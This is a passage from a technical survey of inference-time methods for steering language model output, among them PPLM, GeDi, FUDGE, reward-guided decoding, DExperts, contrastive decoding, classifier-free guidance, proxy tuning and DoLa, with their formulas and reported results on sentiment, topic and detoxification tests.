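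The sentiment results don't support the conclusion nearly as well. Reranking alone did slightly better than gradient updates alone, and it didn't reduce fluency. For negative sentiment, the updates raised success only from 34.8% to 37.8%, while reranking raised it to 54.8%. The updates lowered the human fluency rating by 0.75 points, but perplexity improved slightly, from 42.1 to 41.8, so the damage would not have been visible from perplexity alone.

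They also tested Bayes' rule directly, multiplying each token's probability by the classifier's score. Only 18.9% of the passages had the right sentiment, about the same as for GPT-2 alone. But this wasn't a fair test of reweighting. The classifier was trained on complete sentences, so its scores for fragments may have been inaccurate, and the PPLM version in that comparison, which reached 61.1%, also used reranking.

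Too much control strength made PPLM repeat itself. With the opening "The potato" and a list of science words, a step size of 0.01 produced a passage about research on the health effects of potatoes. At 0.05 the passage began with a potato chip in a laboratory and then repeated the word "experiment", and at 0.1 it contained little but that word. To limit the repetition, Dathathri and colleagues altered only the five most recent positions when they used word lists, and took smaller steps where a listed word was unlikely. They could also stop the updates after 20 tokens. The share of passages on topic still ranged from 27.2% for military subjects to 69.4% for politics.

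The researchers tested toxicity with strings of text that others had designed to provoke racist output. The share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the share fell for two and rose from 8% to 10% for the third. Later tests by outside groups found a much smaller effect.

The cached keys and values are activations, so PPLM was already a form of activation control in 2019. Unlike the steering vectors of 2022 and 2023, which add the same direction throughout, PPLM computes a new change for each token, which requires several forward and backward passes through the whole model.

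### GeDi and the use of two language models

Those passes made PPLM very slow on larger models. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), compared with 0.060 seconds for the model alone. With PPLM, a 256-token passage would take more than 13 minutes. Their own method took 0.095 seconds per token, or 24 seconds for the passage.

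GeDi is fast because its classifier is itself a language model. Krause and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-2 on labeled texts, each with a code for its label at the start. Given the code for "positive", this guide predicts the next token as it would appear in a positive text. One pass with that code and one with the code for "negative" give two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule then converts them into classifier scores:

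$$p(a \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{p(a) \prod_{j \le t} p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a)}{p(a) \prod_{j \le t} p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a) + p(\bar{a}) \prod_{j \le t} p(x_j \mid x_{<j}, \bar{a})}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the opposite attribute. In the toy case, suppose that "The service was" is equally likely in positive and negative texts. If the guide gives "great" a probability of 0.45 with the positive code and 0.05 with the negative one, its score is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 for "slow" would give 0.2.

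Comparing the two codes also cancels out whatever they have in common. A guide trained on film reviews assigns a relatively high probability to words such as "cinematic" with either code. If that probability is 0.1 in both cases, the score is a neutral 0.5, so the guide doesn't push every text toward the language of film reviews.

Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of book chapters. Annotators said that 61% of the positive continuations the guide wrote by itself resembled film reviews, compared with only 2% when it guided GPT-2 XL. The positive continuations scored 3.65 out of 5 for positivity with GeDi, 3.53 with PPLM and 3.18 with GPT-2 XL alone. The difference between GeDi and PPLM was larger for negative continuations, which scored 1.98 with GeDi and 2.62 with PPLM.

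GeDi needed several changes to the plain formula to get these results. In a long text, the evidence from earlier tokens accumulates until one more token hardly changes the score, so GeDi divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text. It also uses a control strength above 1 and removes many of the lowest-scoring tokens. Krause and colleagues chose the settings partly by looking at the output and called these additions heuristics that weren't necessarily optimal.

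They also trained the guide both to predict text and to classify it, since a model trained only to predict text tends to be a mediocre classifier. For news topics, this raised the share of passages that an independent classifier assigned to the intended topic from 61% to 74%. Human ratings of relevance rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5 for business and from 1.31 to 3.81 for sport, while linguistic quality fell slightly. The guide had learned only four topics, but when given the name of another, such as climate, it could also steer text generated from short, neutral prompts towards that topic. This worked less well with longer prompts.

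On prompts chosen to provoke aggressive text, GeDi lowered the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. Annotators rated the guided text's quality 3.44 out of 4, slightly above GPT-2 XL's 3.23.

### FUDGE and the prediction of how a text will end

The shared rule uses the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, but a sentence classifier usually scores only the text so far. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict the probability for the finished text. They cut each training text at every position and gave each opening fragment the label of the complete text. For example, "The service was slow at first and then wonderful" is positive, so the fragment "The service was slow" is also labeled positive. If a fifth of the training texts that begin this way are positive, the best prediction for the fragment is 0.2.

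During generation, FUDGE multiplies the probabilities of the 200 most likely tokens by the classifier's predictions. It needs the model's logits but not its activations. To control several attributes at once, it multiplies the predictions of separate classifiers, which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far.

Poetry requires this kind of planning. Yang and Klein gave FUDGE the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to have ten syllables with alternating stress, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained a classifier for each requirement on 10 million passages written by GPT-2. These passages contained essentially no correct couplets.

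FUDGE met all three requirements 44% of the time. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on similar data met them 21% of the time, and both PPLM and plain GPT-2 scored zero. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejected archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. One successful line, which had to rhyme with "fear", ended "That's pretty clear", where "pretty" added the two syllables needed to put the rhyme at the end of the line. The strict form made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 44.3 to 70.9.

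To test topic control, Yang and Klein used the same seven topics and 20 openings as Dathathri and colleagues. Annotators judged 74% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, compared with 45% for PPLM without reranking, and rated FUDGE slightly higher for fluency (4.16 against 4.05). FUDGE generated all 420 passages in 15 minutes, while PPLM needed a few hours.

This result weakens the earlier conclusion that changing hidden states works better, because FUDGE only reweights the output. The word-list baseline raised a listed word's probability only at the point where the word could appear. FUDGE also favours words that make a listed word likely later. In a passage about space, it generated "a mysterious ship", which contains no listed words, and this led to "Earth", which was on the list. Guiding the text before a listed word could appear seems to have mattered more than whether the method changed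 activations or probabilities.

The effect was smaller when the content of the text was fixed. Yang and Klein tried to make English translations of informal Spanish conversations more formal. FUDGE raised an automatic formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and slightly improved the match with reference translations, from 16.98 to 17.96 on the 100-point BLEU scale. A separate model that rewrote the translations in a formal style scored 0.96 for formality, but its BLEU score was only 7.87 because it lost much of the meaning.

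### From attributes to rewards

After 2021, developers increasingly wanted to control qualities such as helpfulness, which have no simple yes-or-no label. They measured them with a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score $r$ and typically learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. Reward-guided decoding puts this score into the shared rule:

$$p_{\text{controlled}}(v) \propto p(v \mid x_{<i}) \, e^{\beta r(x_{<i},\, v)}$$

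Here $\beta$ is the control strength. Setting $r$ to $\log p(a \mid x_{<i}, v)$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives back Bayes' rule. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out, methods of this kind differ primarily in how they define or approximate the reward. If the reward is between 0 and 1, the formula never rules out a token completely, since even a reward of zero gives a factor of $e^0 = 1$. Strong control then requires a large $\beta$.

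Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, used a small GPT-2 model as the guide to score the 20 or 50 most likely tokens. Since the guide reads from left to right, it can cache the text so far and process only the new token for each candidate. They trained it to predict the final score from every prefix and gave more weight to longer prefixes, so that an error at the twentieth token counted 20 times as much as an error at the first.

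With 20 candidates per token and $\beta = 100$, the toxicity probability of GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.257 to 0.005, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.7. At this strength, a reward advantage of 0.03 multiplies a token's odds over another by about 20. Raising $\beta$ to 300 lowered the toxicity probability to 0.001, but perplexity rose to 20.0 and the text became more repetitive.

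The method more than tripled the computation for GPT-2 Large. For LLaMA 65B, a much larger model, the same small guide added about 3%. The guide was less effective on LLaMA, however, lowering the toxicity probability from 0.215 to 0.081 at the same strength. Deng and Raffel suspected that the cause was a mismatch between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. LLaMA can split a word differently from the GPT-2 guide, which then receives sequences unlike those in its training data.

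*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* defines the guide's score as an estimate of a value function, the average reward that the finished text would receive if the unguided model completed it. In the toy case, where the reward is 1 for a positive review and 0 otherwise, the value is 0.46 after "The service was" and 0.9 after "The service was great". A text's value equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the model's probabilities for each next token. A guide can be trained on this relation or, as in FUDGE, on complete texts. The paper proves that FUDGE's training approaches the same function when the model wrote the training texts.

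Using this value in the formula gives the best possible trade-off, at each token, between expected reward and KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning makes a similar trade-off when it changes the weights. But the guarantee requires exact values, and the estimates in the experiments were far from exact. On pairs of finished answers, the guides picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train them and 50% for guessing.

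Token-by-token guidance worked well for making replies longer but improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. Guiding the model in blocks of up to 32 tokens worked better. The model writes several versions of the next block, the guide picks the one with the highest value, and the model continues from there. This improved helpfulness substantially, though not as much as best-of-$K$ sampling, which writes $K$ complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the aim was longer replies, choosing among six versions of each block worked as well as choosing among 50 complete answers. The guide also worked on larger models of the same family without retraining.

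### Scoring unfinished and unfamiliar text

Every method in this family relies on scores for unfinished texts, and a reward model may have had no training on them. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only on complete answers can give arbitrary scores to incomplete ones. The usual training loss for a pair of answers is

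$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. The loss contains no scores for partial answers, so training doesn't determine them. A reward model could score every partial answer as 0 and still rank the finished ones perfectly. Until the last token, all candidates would then have the same factor in the formula, and the "guided" text would be exactly what the model would have written anyway.

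This is an extreme case, and in practice the scores of partial answers do carry information. ARGS, which Khanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a reward model trained on complete texts. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used 50 prompts to measure the correlation between a reward model's partial scores and its final score. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of text and 0.97 after the third. The paper concludes that partial scores are strongly predictive, but a correlation of 0.51 means the first block's score explains only about a quarter of the variation in the final score. The guide is therefore least reliable at the start of an answer, where its choices affect the most text.

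Rashid and colleagues' remedy resembles FUDGE's. They cut both answers in each pair to the same length and trained the reward model to score the beginning of the better answer higher. The two beginnings might look equally good to a person, but over many examples the score comes to reflect which one is more likely to lead to a preferred answer. On summaries, the average reward rose to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of PPO, a reinforcement learning method that retrains the model. Best-of-10 sampling reached 2.2 and required more computation.

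On dialogue, where the guide was about 20 times smaller than the model, it scored −0.88 against −0.97 for ARGS, a difference within the margin of error. Best-of-10 sampling reached 0.17, so guiding unfinished text can apparently still be much less useful than choosing among complete answers.

Guidance can also lead to text unlike anything in the guide's training data. The model's own probabilities offer some protection against the guide's errors on such text. Suppose the guide wrongly gives a score of 1 to a garbled token to which the model assigns a probability of only 0.0001. Under Bayes' rule in the toy case, the token would still have only about a 0.02% chance of appearing. But with the exponential formula and $\beta = 100$, its advantage of 0.1 over "great" multiplies its relative weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, making it seven times as likely as "great".

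This is a good reason, besides saving time, to score only the most likely tokens. In Deng and Raffel's tests at $\beta = 100$, widening the choice from 20 to 50 tokens raised perplexity from 13.7 to 19.0 and hardly lowered toxicity. The drawback is that the guide can't restore a suitable word outside the top 20.

There is another mismatch even when the guide was trained on the model's own writing. FUDGE and the value function estimate what will happen if the unguided model finishes the text, but the program will intervene again at the next token. Strong guidance soon produces texts that the model rarely wrote during training, so the guide has been trained on few examples like them.

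### Reward-guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call this work inference-time or test-time alignment, and it remains active. One line of it replaces the separate scoring of candidates with an autoregressive reward model, which *GenARM* introduced in 2024. As *PARM* (2025) explains, the reward of a text is the sum of log-probabilities from a second language model:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

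Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_r$ is a language model trained to give preferred answers higher rewards than rejected ones. As in GeDi, a single pass gives rewards for the whole vocabulary. The controlled probability of token $v$ is proportional to $p(v)\,\pi_r(v)^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the control strength. Every partial answer has a defined reward, which removes the arbitrariness that Rashid and colleagues identified in ordinary reward models. These rewards may still be inaccurate, because the training labels apply to whole answers.

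*LLMdoctor* (2026) criticizes this approach for training token scores to match judgments of complete texts. It instead derives token-level rewards from differences in the large model's behaviour on human preference data, and uses them to train a smaller guide. *PARM* and *UniARM* (2026) handle several objectives at once, so a user can change the balance between them without retraining the large model. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about images. It presents the method as a way to train a model with one or seven billion parameters and use it to guide a 70-billion-parameter model that would be too expensive to train.

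Setting the control strength is still a problem, especially when an answer should be both helpful and safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calculates the balance between a reward and a safety cost instead of relying on manual tuning. The combined score can go into any of these decoding methods, but its usefulness depends on the models that estimate reward and cost.

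Other methods guide larger units than tokens. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of an answer, to choose among candidate continuations. A step gives the reward model more to score than a single token does, and the language model generates each candidate without interference. But the reward model can only choose among the candidates generated. If 1% of the language model's continuations are suitable, a set of eight will include a suitable one only about 8% of the time.

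Generating many candidates also takes a lot of computation. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small model to draft the candidates and a reward model to select among them. The method approximates the distribution that the large model would give under the exponential formula. On mathematics and science questions, it was more accurate than ordinary selection among the small model's candidates. In some settings it also beat selection among the large model's candidates, and it cut response time by up to 28%.

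## Combining the model with expert and anti-expert models, from 2021

Guided decoding can also combine the next-token probabilities of several language models instead of using a classifier or a reward model. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *DEXPERTS* with two small language models, an expert and an anti-expert, which were trained further on text with the wanted and unwanted attribute, respectively.

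### From a product of experts to the DExperts rule

The method builds on the product of experts, which Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002. A product of experts multiplies the probabilities that several models give to each outcome and rescales the results to sum to one. In the toy case of "The service was", suppose that an expert on positive reviews gives "great" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.35, "slow" 0.1 and "awful" 0.05. Multiplying these by the base model's probabilities and rescaling gives "awful" a probability of 0.04, whereas averaging the two models would give it 0.125. A very low probability from any one model can therefore nearly rule out a token.

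A plain product would also carry over the expert's other habits, such as the vocabulary of film reviews. DExperts therefore divides by the probabilities of an anti-expert trained on the same kind of text, which cancels out what the two share, as GeDi's comparison of two codes does. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the rule is

$$\tilde{p}(v) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\big)_v$$

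Logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, which the softmax removes, so this is the same as

$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto p(v)\left(\frac{p^+(v)}{p^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

GeDi turns its comparison into a score between 0 and 1, whereas the ratio in DExperts has no upper limit.

| Next token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio | Result at α = 1 | Result at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
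| slow | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| awful | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1.75 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Doubling the control strength mainly makes the text less varied. It raises the combined share of the two positive words only from 94% to nearly 100%, but it more than halves the probability of "fine", because "great" has the higher ratio and takes probability from it. The KL divergence from the base model rises from 0.56 to 0.94.

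The ratio is least reliable for very unlikely tokens, because both of its probabilities are tiny. Suppose the base model and the expert both give a garbled token a probability of one in a million, and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion. The ratio is 1,000, and at α = 2 the token would have an 11% chance of appearing. DExperts prevents this by limiting the candidates to the base model's nucleus before applying the ratio.

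### The detoxification experiment

Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic reader comments and the expert on 1.4 million non-toxic ones, all labeled by people. They steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) at α = 2 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They ran PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it was so slow. They used a larger GPT-2 model to measure the perplexity of the output.

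| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.118 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 32.41 |

The non-toxic expert hardly improved on GPT-2 when it generated text by itself, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. An expert and anti-expert with 124 million parameters each lowered toxicity as much as models the size of the base model, but the text had higher perplexity.

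The version with only an anti-expert uses the base model as its own expert, which gives the logits $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$. It needs no examples of acceptable text, and it produced less toxic text than GeDi. But its output was more repetitive, with a distinct three-word score of 0.73 compared with 0.84 for the full method. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast, since the base model and the anti-expert differ in more than toxicity.

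The comments came from a competition organized by Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, so the training data and the test may reflect the same notion of toxicity, which makes the human ratings important. In comparisons on 120 prompts, raters picked the DExperts text as less toxic 10 percentage points more often than they picked GPT-2's, and found the two equally fluent. This advantage looks small next to the automatic result, probably in part because raters compared individual continuations, not the worst of 25.

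DExperts also needs little data. It lowered toxicity to about GeDi's level with about 650 comments' worth of text for each guide and about three minutes of training on one graphics processor. A website could therefore train an anti-expert on examples of what it considers abuse. Liu and colleagues also steered the Ada version of GPT-3, whose provider returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Reweighting those 100 lowered the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, so the method doesn't need the probabilities of all tokens.

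### Sentiment, and later tests of DExperts

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert models on roughly 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative film reviews and raised the strength to 3.2. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50% to 94%. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the share reached only 36%, but this was better than GeDi's 27%.

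The anti-expert alone was much weaker here, with 61% on neutral prompts and 4% on negative ones. The toy case shows why steering away from negative text doesn't necessarily produce positive text. With only the anti-expert and α = 1, "great" rises to 0.6, but "fine" falls from 0.2 to 0.13 because the anti-expert gives it no lower a probability than the base model does. "Slow" stays at 0.2, so it ends up more likely than "fine".

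The method can also lose the meaning of a sentence it rewrites, because the sentiment guides don't receive the original as input. When Liu and colleagues combined the guides with a model that reproduces its input, a complaint that mentioned good food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant".

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tested DExperts on the newer Mistral 7B. People rated the output from 1 to 10. Compared with always taking the base model's most likely token, DExperts raised the non-toxicity rating from 6.48 to 7.22 and lowered fluency from 7.49 to 7.15. The gain in positive sentiment, from 7.26 to 7.39, was well within the spread of the ratings, while fluency fell from 7.60 to 6.84. Prompting the instruction-tuned version of Mistral for suitable text worked better on every measure, with 7.86 for non-toxicity and 8.11 for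 sentiment. The test used only 50 prompts per task, but prompting also beat DExperts when both used the instruction-tuned model to write world news, sensational articles and exciting stories.

### Contrastive decoding

Training an anti-expert requires examples of bad text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, avoided this by using a small, untuned model from the same family, which they call the amateur. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting their predictions should weaken those habits in the large model. The aim is better text in general, with no particular attribute. The score is

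$$\text{score}(v) = \log p_{\text{large}}(v) - \log p_{\text{small}}(v)$$

for tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of its most likely token's, and minus infinity for all others. A beam search looks for the text with the highest total score.

The cutoff matters even more than in DExperts, because the difference alone has no separate term for the large model's probabilities. In one example, "NetMessage" had the highest difference in the whole vocabulary, although it was a nonsensical continuation with a probability of three in a billion under the large model. The difference can also be too low for correct tokens that are easy to predict. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is close to zero and worse endings would score higher. The cutoff prevents this by leaving "orn" as the only option. When Li and colleagues removed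 the cutoff, the perplexity of the output rose from about 18 to about 200,000.

They tested the method on news, Wikipedia articles and stories. On average, raters preferred its coherence 2.6 times as often as that of nucleus sampling, and its fluency 1.4 times as often. For stories by GPT-2 XL, however, more raters preferred the fluency of the nucleus text. In summarization, subtracting a small model gave worse results than ordinary beam search, presumably because the small model's most likely summaries were already good.

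A good amateur model shares the large model's faults but not its strengths. Li and colleagues got the best results with the smallest neural model in each family, while a simple model of three-word sequences made too many unrelated errors to help. The amateur can also be an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. This worked best in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025), which used models of about 100 million parameters to write training data. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) reports a similar result for continuous diffusion models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. In that work, weaker versions that behaved too much like the final model consistently pushed the text too far.

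Independent results on larger models are less favourable. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) subtracted the predictions of LLaMA 7B from those of larger LLaMA models. The 33-billion-parameter model became more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but mainly because it replied "I have no comment" to 63% of the questions, up from 38%. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 33.8% to 28.4%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model already reasons to some degree, so subtracting its predictions also removes some of the larger model's reasoning.

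A later formula keeps the large model's preference and makes the control strength adjustable. In the notation of *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), the logits are $(1+\beta)s_e - \beta s_a$, where $s_e$ comes from the large model, $s_a$ comes from the amateur, and $\beta$ is the control strength. DExperts has the same form when it uses only an anti-expert.

### Classifier-free guidance

The two predictions can even come from a single model, run once with the prompt and once without it. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took this idea from image generators. If $c$ is the prompt, Bayes' rule says that the probability of the prompt given the text is proportional to $p(\text{text} \mid c)/p(\text{text})$. The model can therefore serve as its own classifier of how well a text fits the prompt. Raising that factor to the power γ gives

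$$\log \hat{p}(v) = \log p(v \mid x_{<i}) + \gamma\big(\log p(v \mid x_{<i}, c) - \log p(v \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

up to a constant. At γ = 0 the model ignores the prompt, at γ = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. Suppose a request for a positive review changes the toy probabilities to 0.45 for "great", 0.2 for "slow", 0.1 for "awful" and 0.25 for "fine". At γ = 2, "great" then rises further to 0.58. The rule is equivalent to DExperts with a strength of γ − 1, the prompted model as both base and expert, and the unprompted model as anti-expert.

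A negative prompt can replace the empty one. Sanchez and colleagues used a chatbot's default instructions as the negative prompt and changed one detail in the main prompt, for example asking for a sad response, so that the subtraction isolated the change. At γ = 3, raters judged that the guided answer followed the changed instructions better 75% of the time, and found it no less relevant to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4. The study collected 611 votes across six values of γ, so each figure is based on roughly a hundred votes.

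Results on standard tests were mixed. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA 7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, higher than the 77.9% scored by PaLM, a Google model 77 times its size, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. For a small programming model, γ = 1.1 raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 11.0% to 11.8%, but γ = 2 lowered it to 8.6%. With 100 attempts per problem, even γ = 1.1 reduced the share solved, from 22.0% to 20.1%. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which makes repeated attempts more alike.

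*Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured the same trade-off in masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Weak guidance can improve both fluency and control, but strong guidance can damage both. Perplexity, where lower is better, was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5 on all seven tasks. For sentiment, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31 at that weight. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, depending on the task, and the success rate had also begun to fall on most tasks.

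### Proxy tuning

DExperts can also transfer the effects of instruction tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took a small model before and after tuning and added the difference to a large base model:

$$\tilde{p}(v) = \text{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, base}}\big)_v$$

This is the DExperts rule at α = 1. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as the small pair, it closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its official chat version, and 91% of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model.

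Results varied widely by task. On open-ended instructions, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model did almost as well as the chat version, with a win rate of 88.0% against 90.4%. It did better than the chat version on TruthfulQA's open questions, where 85.1% of its answers were both true and informative, against 79.6%. In school mathematics it scored 32.0%, closing only about half the gap between the base model's 9.6% and the chat version's 51.8%.

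Liu and colleagues found that the tokens proxy-tuning promoted most were largely stylistic, such as "common" in "is a common myth". In mathematics, it changed the left-hand sides of equations, where the reasoning happens, more than the results on the right. The missing accuracy may depend on something the large model learns from its own tuning that a small model's tuning can't supply.

Combining models has little benefit when the small one is already specialized for the task, and a developer would do better to run the small model by itself. On one programming test, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.7% and the tuned 7-billion-parameter model alone scored 68.9%. On another, the small model scored three points higher.

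The tuned and untuned pair can also produce training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) has a tuned model write answers while subtracting the predictions of its untuned version, then trains other models on those answers. These models can have any size or architecture because they learn from finished text. Training changes their weights, so only generating the answers is inference-time control.

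### DoLa

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", finds its weaker prediction inside the model. The unembedding matrix can turn an earlier layer's output into a next-token distribution too, not just the last layer's. In an example by Chuang and colleagues, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every depth as the capital of Washington State, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the upper layers. If $q_N$ is the final layer's distribution and $q_M$ an earlier layer's, the score is

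$$\text{score}(v) = \log q_N(v) - \log q_M(v)$$

with the same cutoff as in contrastive decoding. For each token, the program chooses the layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. It chooses from a range of layers that the developer has selected on validation data. The method also needs a penalty on repeated words, since it tends to repeat sentences in long answers.

On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the combined score for truth and informativeness by 12 to 17 points in four LLaMA models. In the 33-billion-parameter model, however, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Its combined score still rose because it declined to answer in 8% of cases instead of 38%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of truthful answers rose from 30.4% to 42.1%.

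DoLa raised accuracy on school mathematics by one to three points in the three larger models and lowered it slightly in the smallest. It did not improve factual accuracy in a small GPT-2 model, and it can't correct a falsehood that a model learned in training. Later researchers have also reported failures of the method.

### Vocabulary, access and speed

Methods that combine separate models add and subtract their scores token by token, so the models must share a vocabulary. A word that is one token in one model and two in another has no matching score to subtract. The tokenizers of closed models are often public, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a developer can check for a match. Classifier-free guidance and DoLa avoid the problem because they use only one model.

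Access to probabilities is a stricter limit. GPT-3 provided probabilities for a hundred tokens per step, which was enough for detoxification. GPT-3.5 provided only five and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so Liu and colleagues could apply proxy tuning only to multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Guides trained on recent news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%. The articles came from searches for those same questions, so a realistic guide would probably help less. DoLa can't be used through an interface that returns only probabilities, because it needs access to the model's inner layers.

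The extra computation depends on the size of the added models. DExperts took twice as long as GPT-2 Large alone when the added models were small, and about 3.6 times as long when they were large. Proxy tuning took about 2.4 times as long as a tuned 13-billion-parameter model, but only 1.5 times as long as a tuned 70-billion-parameter one. Running its three models in parallel removed most of the delay but required three graphics processors instead of one. Classifier-free guidance roughly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues compared it with a model twice the size and found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, while each did better on two of the other four. DoLa added only 1% to 8% to the running time because it reuses a pass the model already makes.

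Speculative decoding can shorten the wait. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) tested training the draft model to imitate the contrastive distribution, since the program samples from it in the end. This wasn't consistently better than imitating the expert alone. Using separate draft models for the expert and the amateur didn't help consistently either, because the formula multiplies the expert draft's errors by 1 + α. The paper's system therefore leaves the amateur out of the drafting and applies the contrast only when checking the proposed tokens.

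## What tests of detoxification found, 2020 to 2026

Gehman and colleagues used their 2020 dataset, *RealToxicityPrompts*, to compare five ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Three work at inference time: the word filter, vocabulary shifting and PPLM, which adjusts the model's cached keys and values with a classifier's gradients. The other two change the weights. In one, they trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. In the other, they trained it on documents labeled toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic label before every prompt. The table gives the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

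| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Training with labels | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Word filter | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.05 |

PPLM had the lowest toxicity scores, but about half of the toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Further training on non-toxic text scored almost as low and did not slow generation. It also did little harm to GPT-2's ability to predict ordinary web text, raising perplexity from 18.0 to 18.6. Vocabulary shifting raised it to 19.0. Gehman and colleagues did not report perplexity for PPLM.

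For 327 prompts, every model tested, controlled or not, wrote at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". The five uncontrolled models all wrote such a continuation for 1,225 prompts. At least 10% of those prompts came from unreliable news sites or from banned or restricted Reddit forums.

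### Why the PPLM results conflict

A year later, Liu and colleagues tested PPLM in their evaluation of DExperts and found almost no effect, with a toxicity probability of 0.518 compared with 0.520 for GPT-2 Large alone. A third test helps to explain the difference. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran PPLM on a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters.

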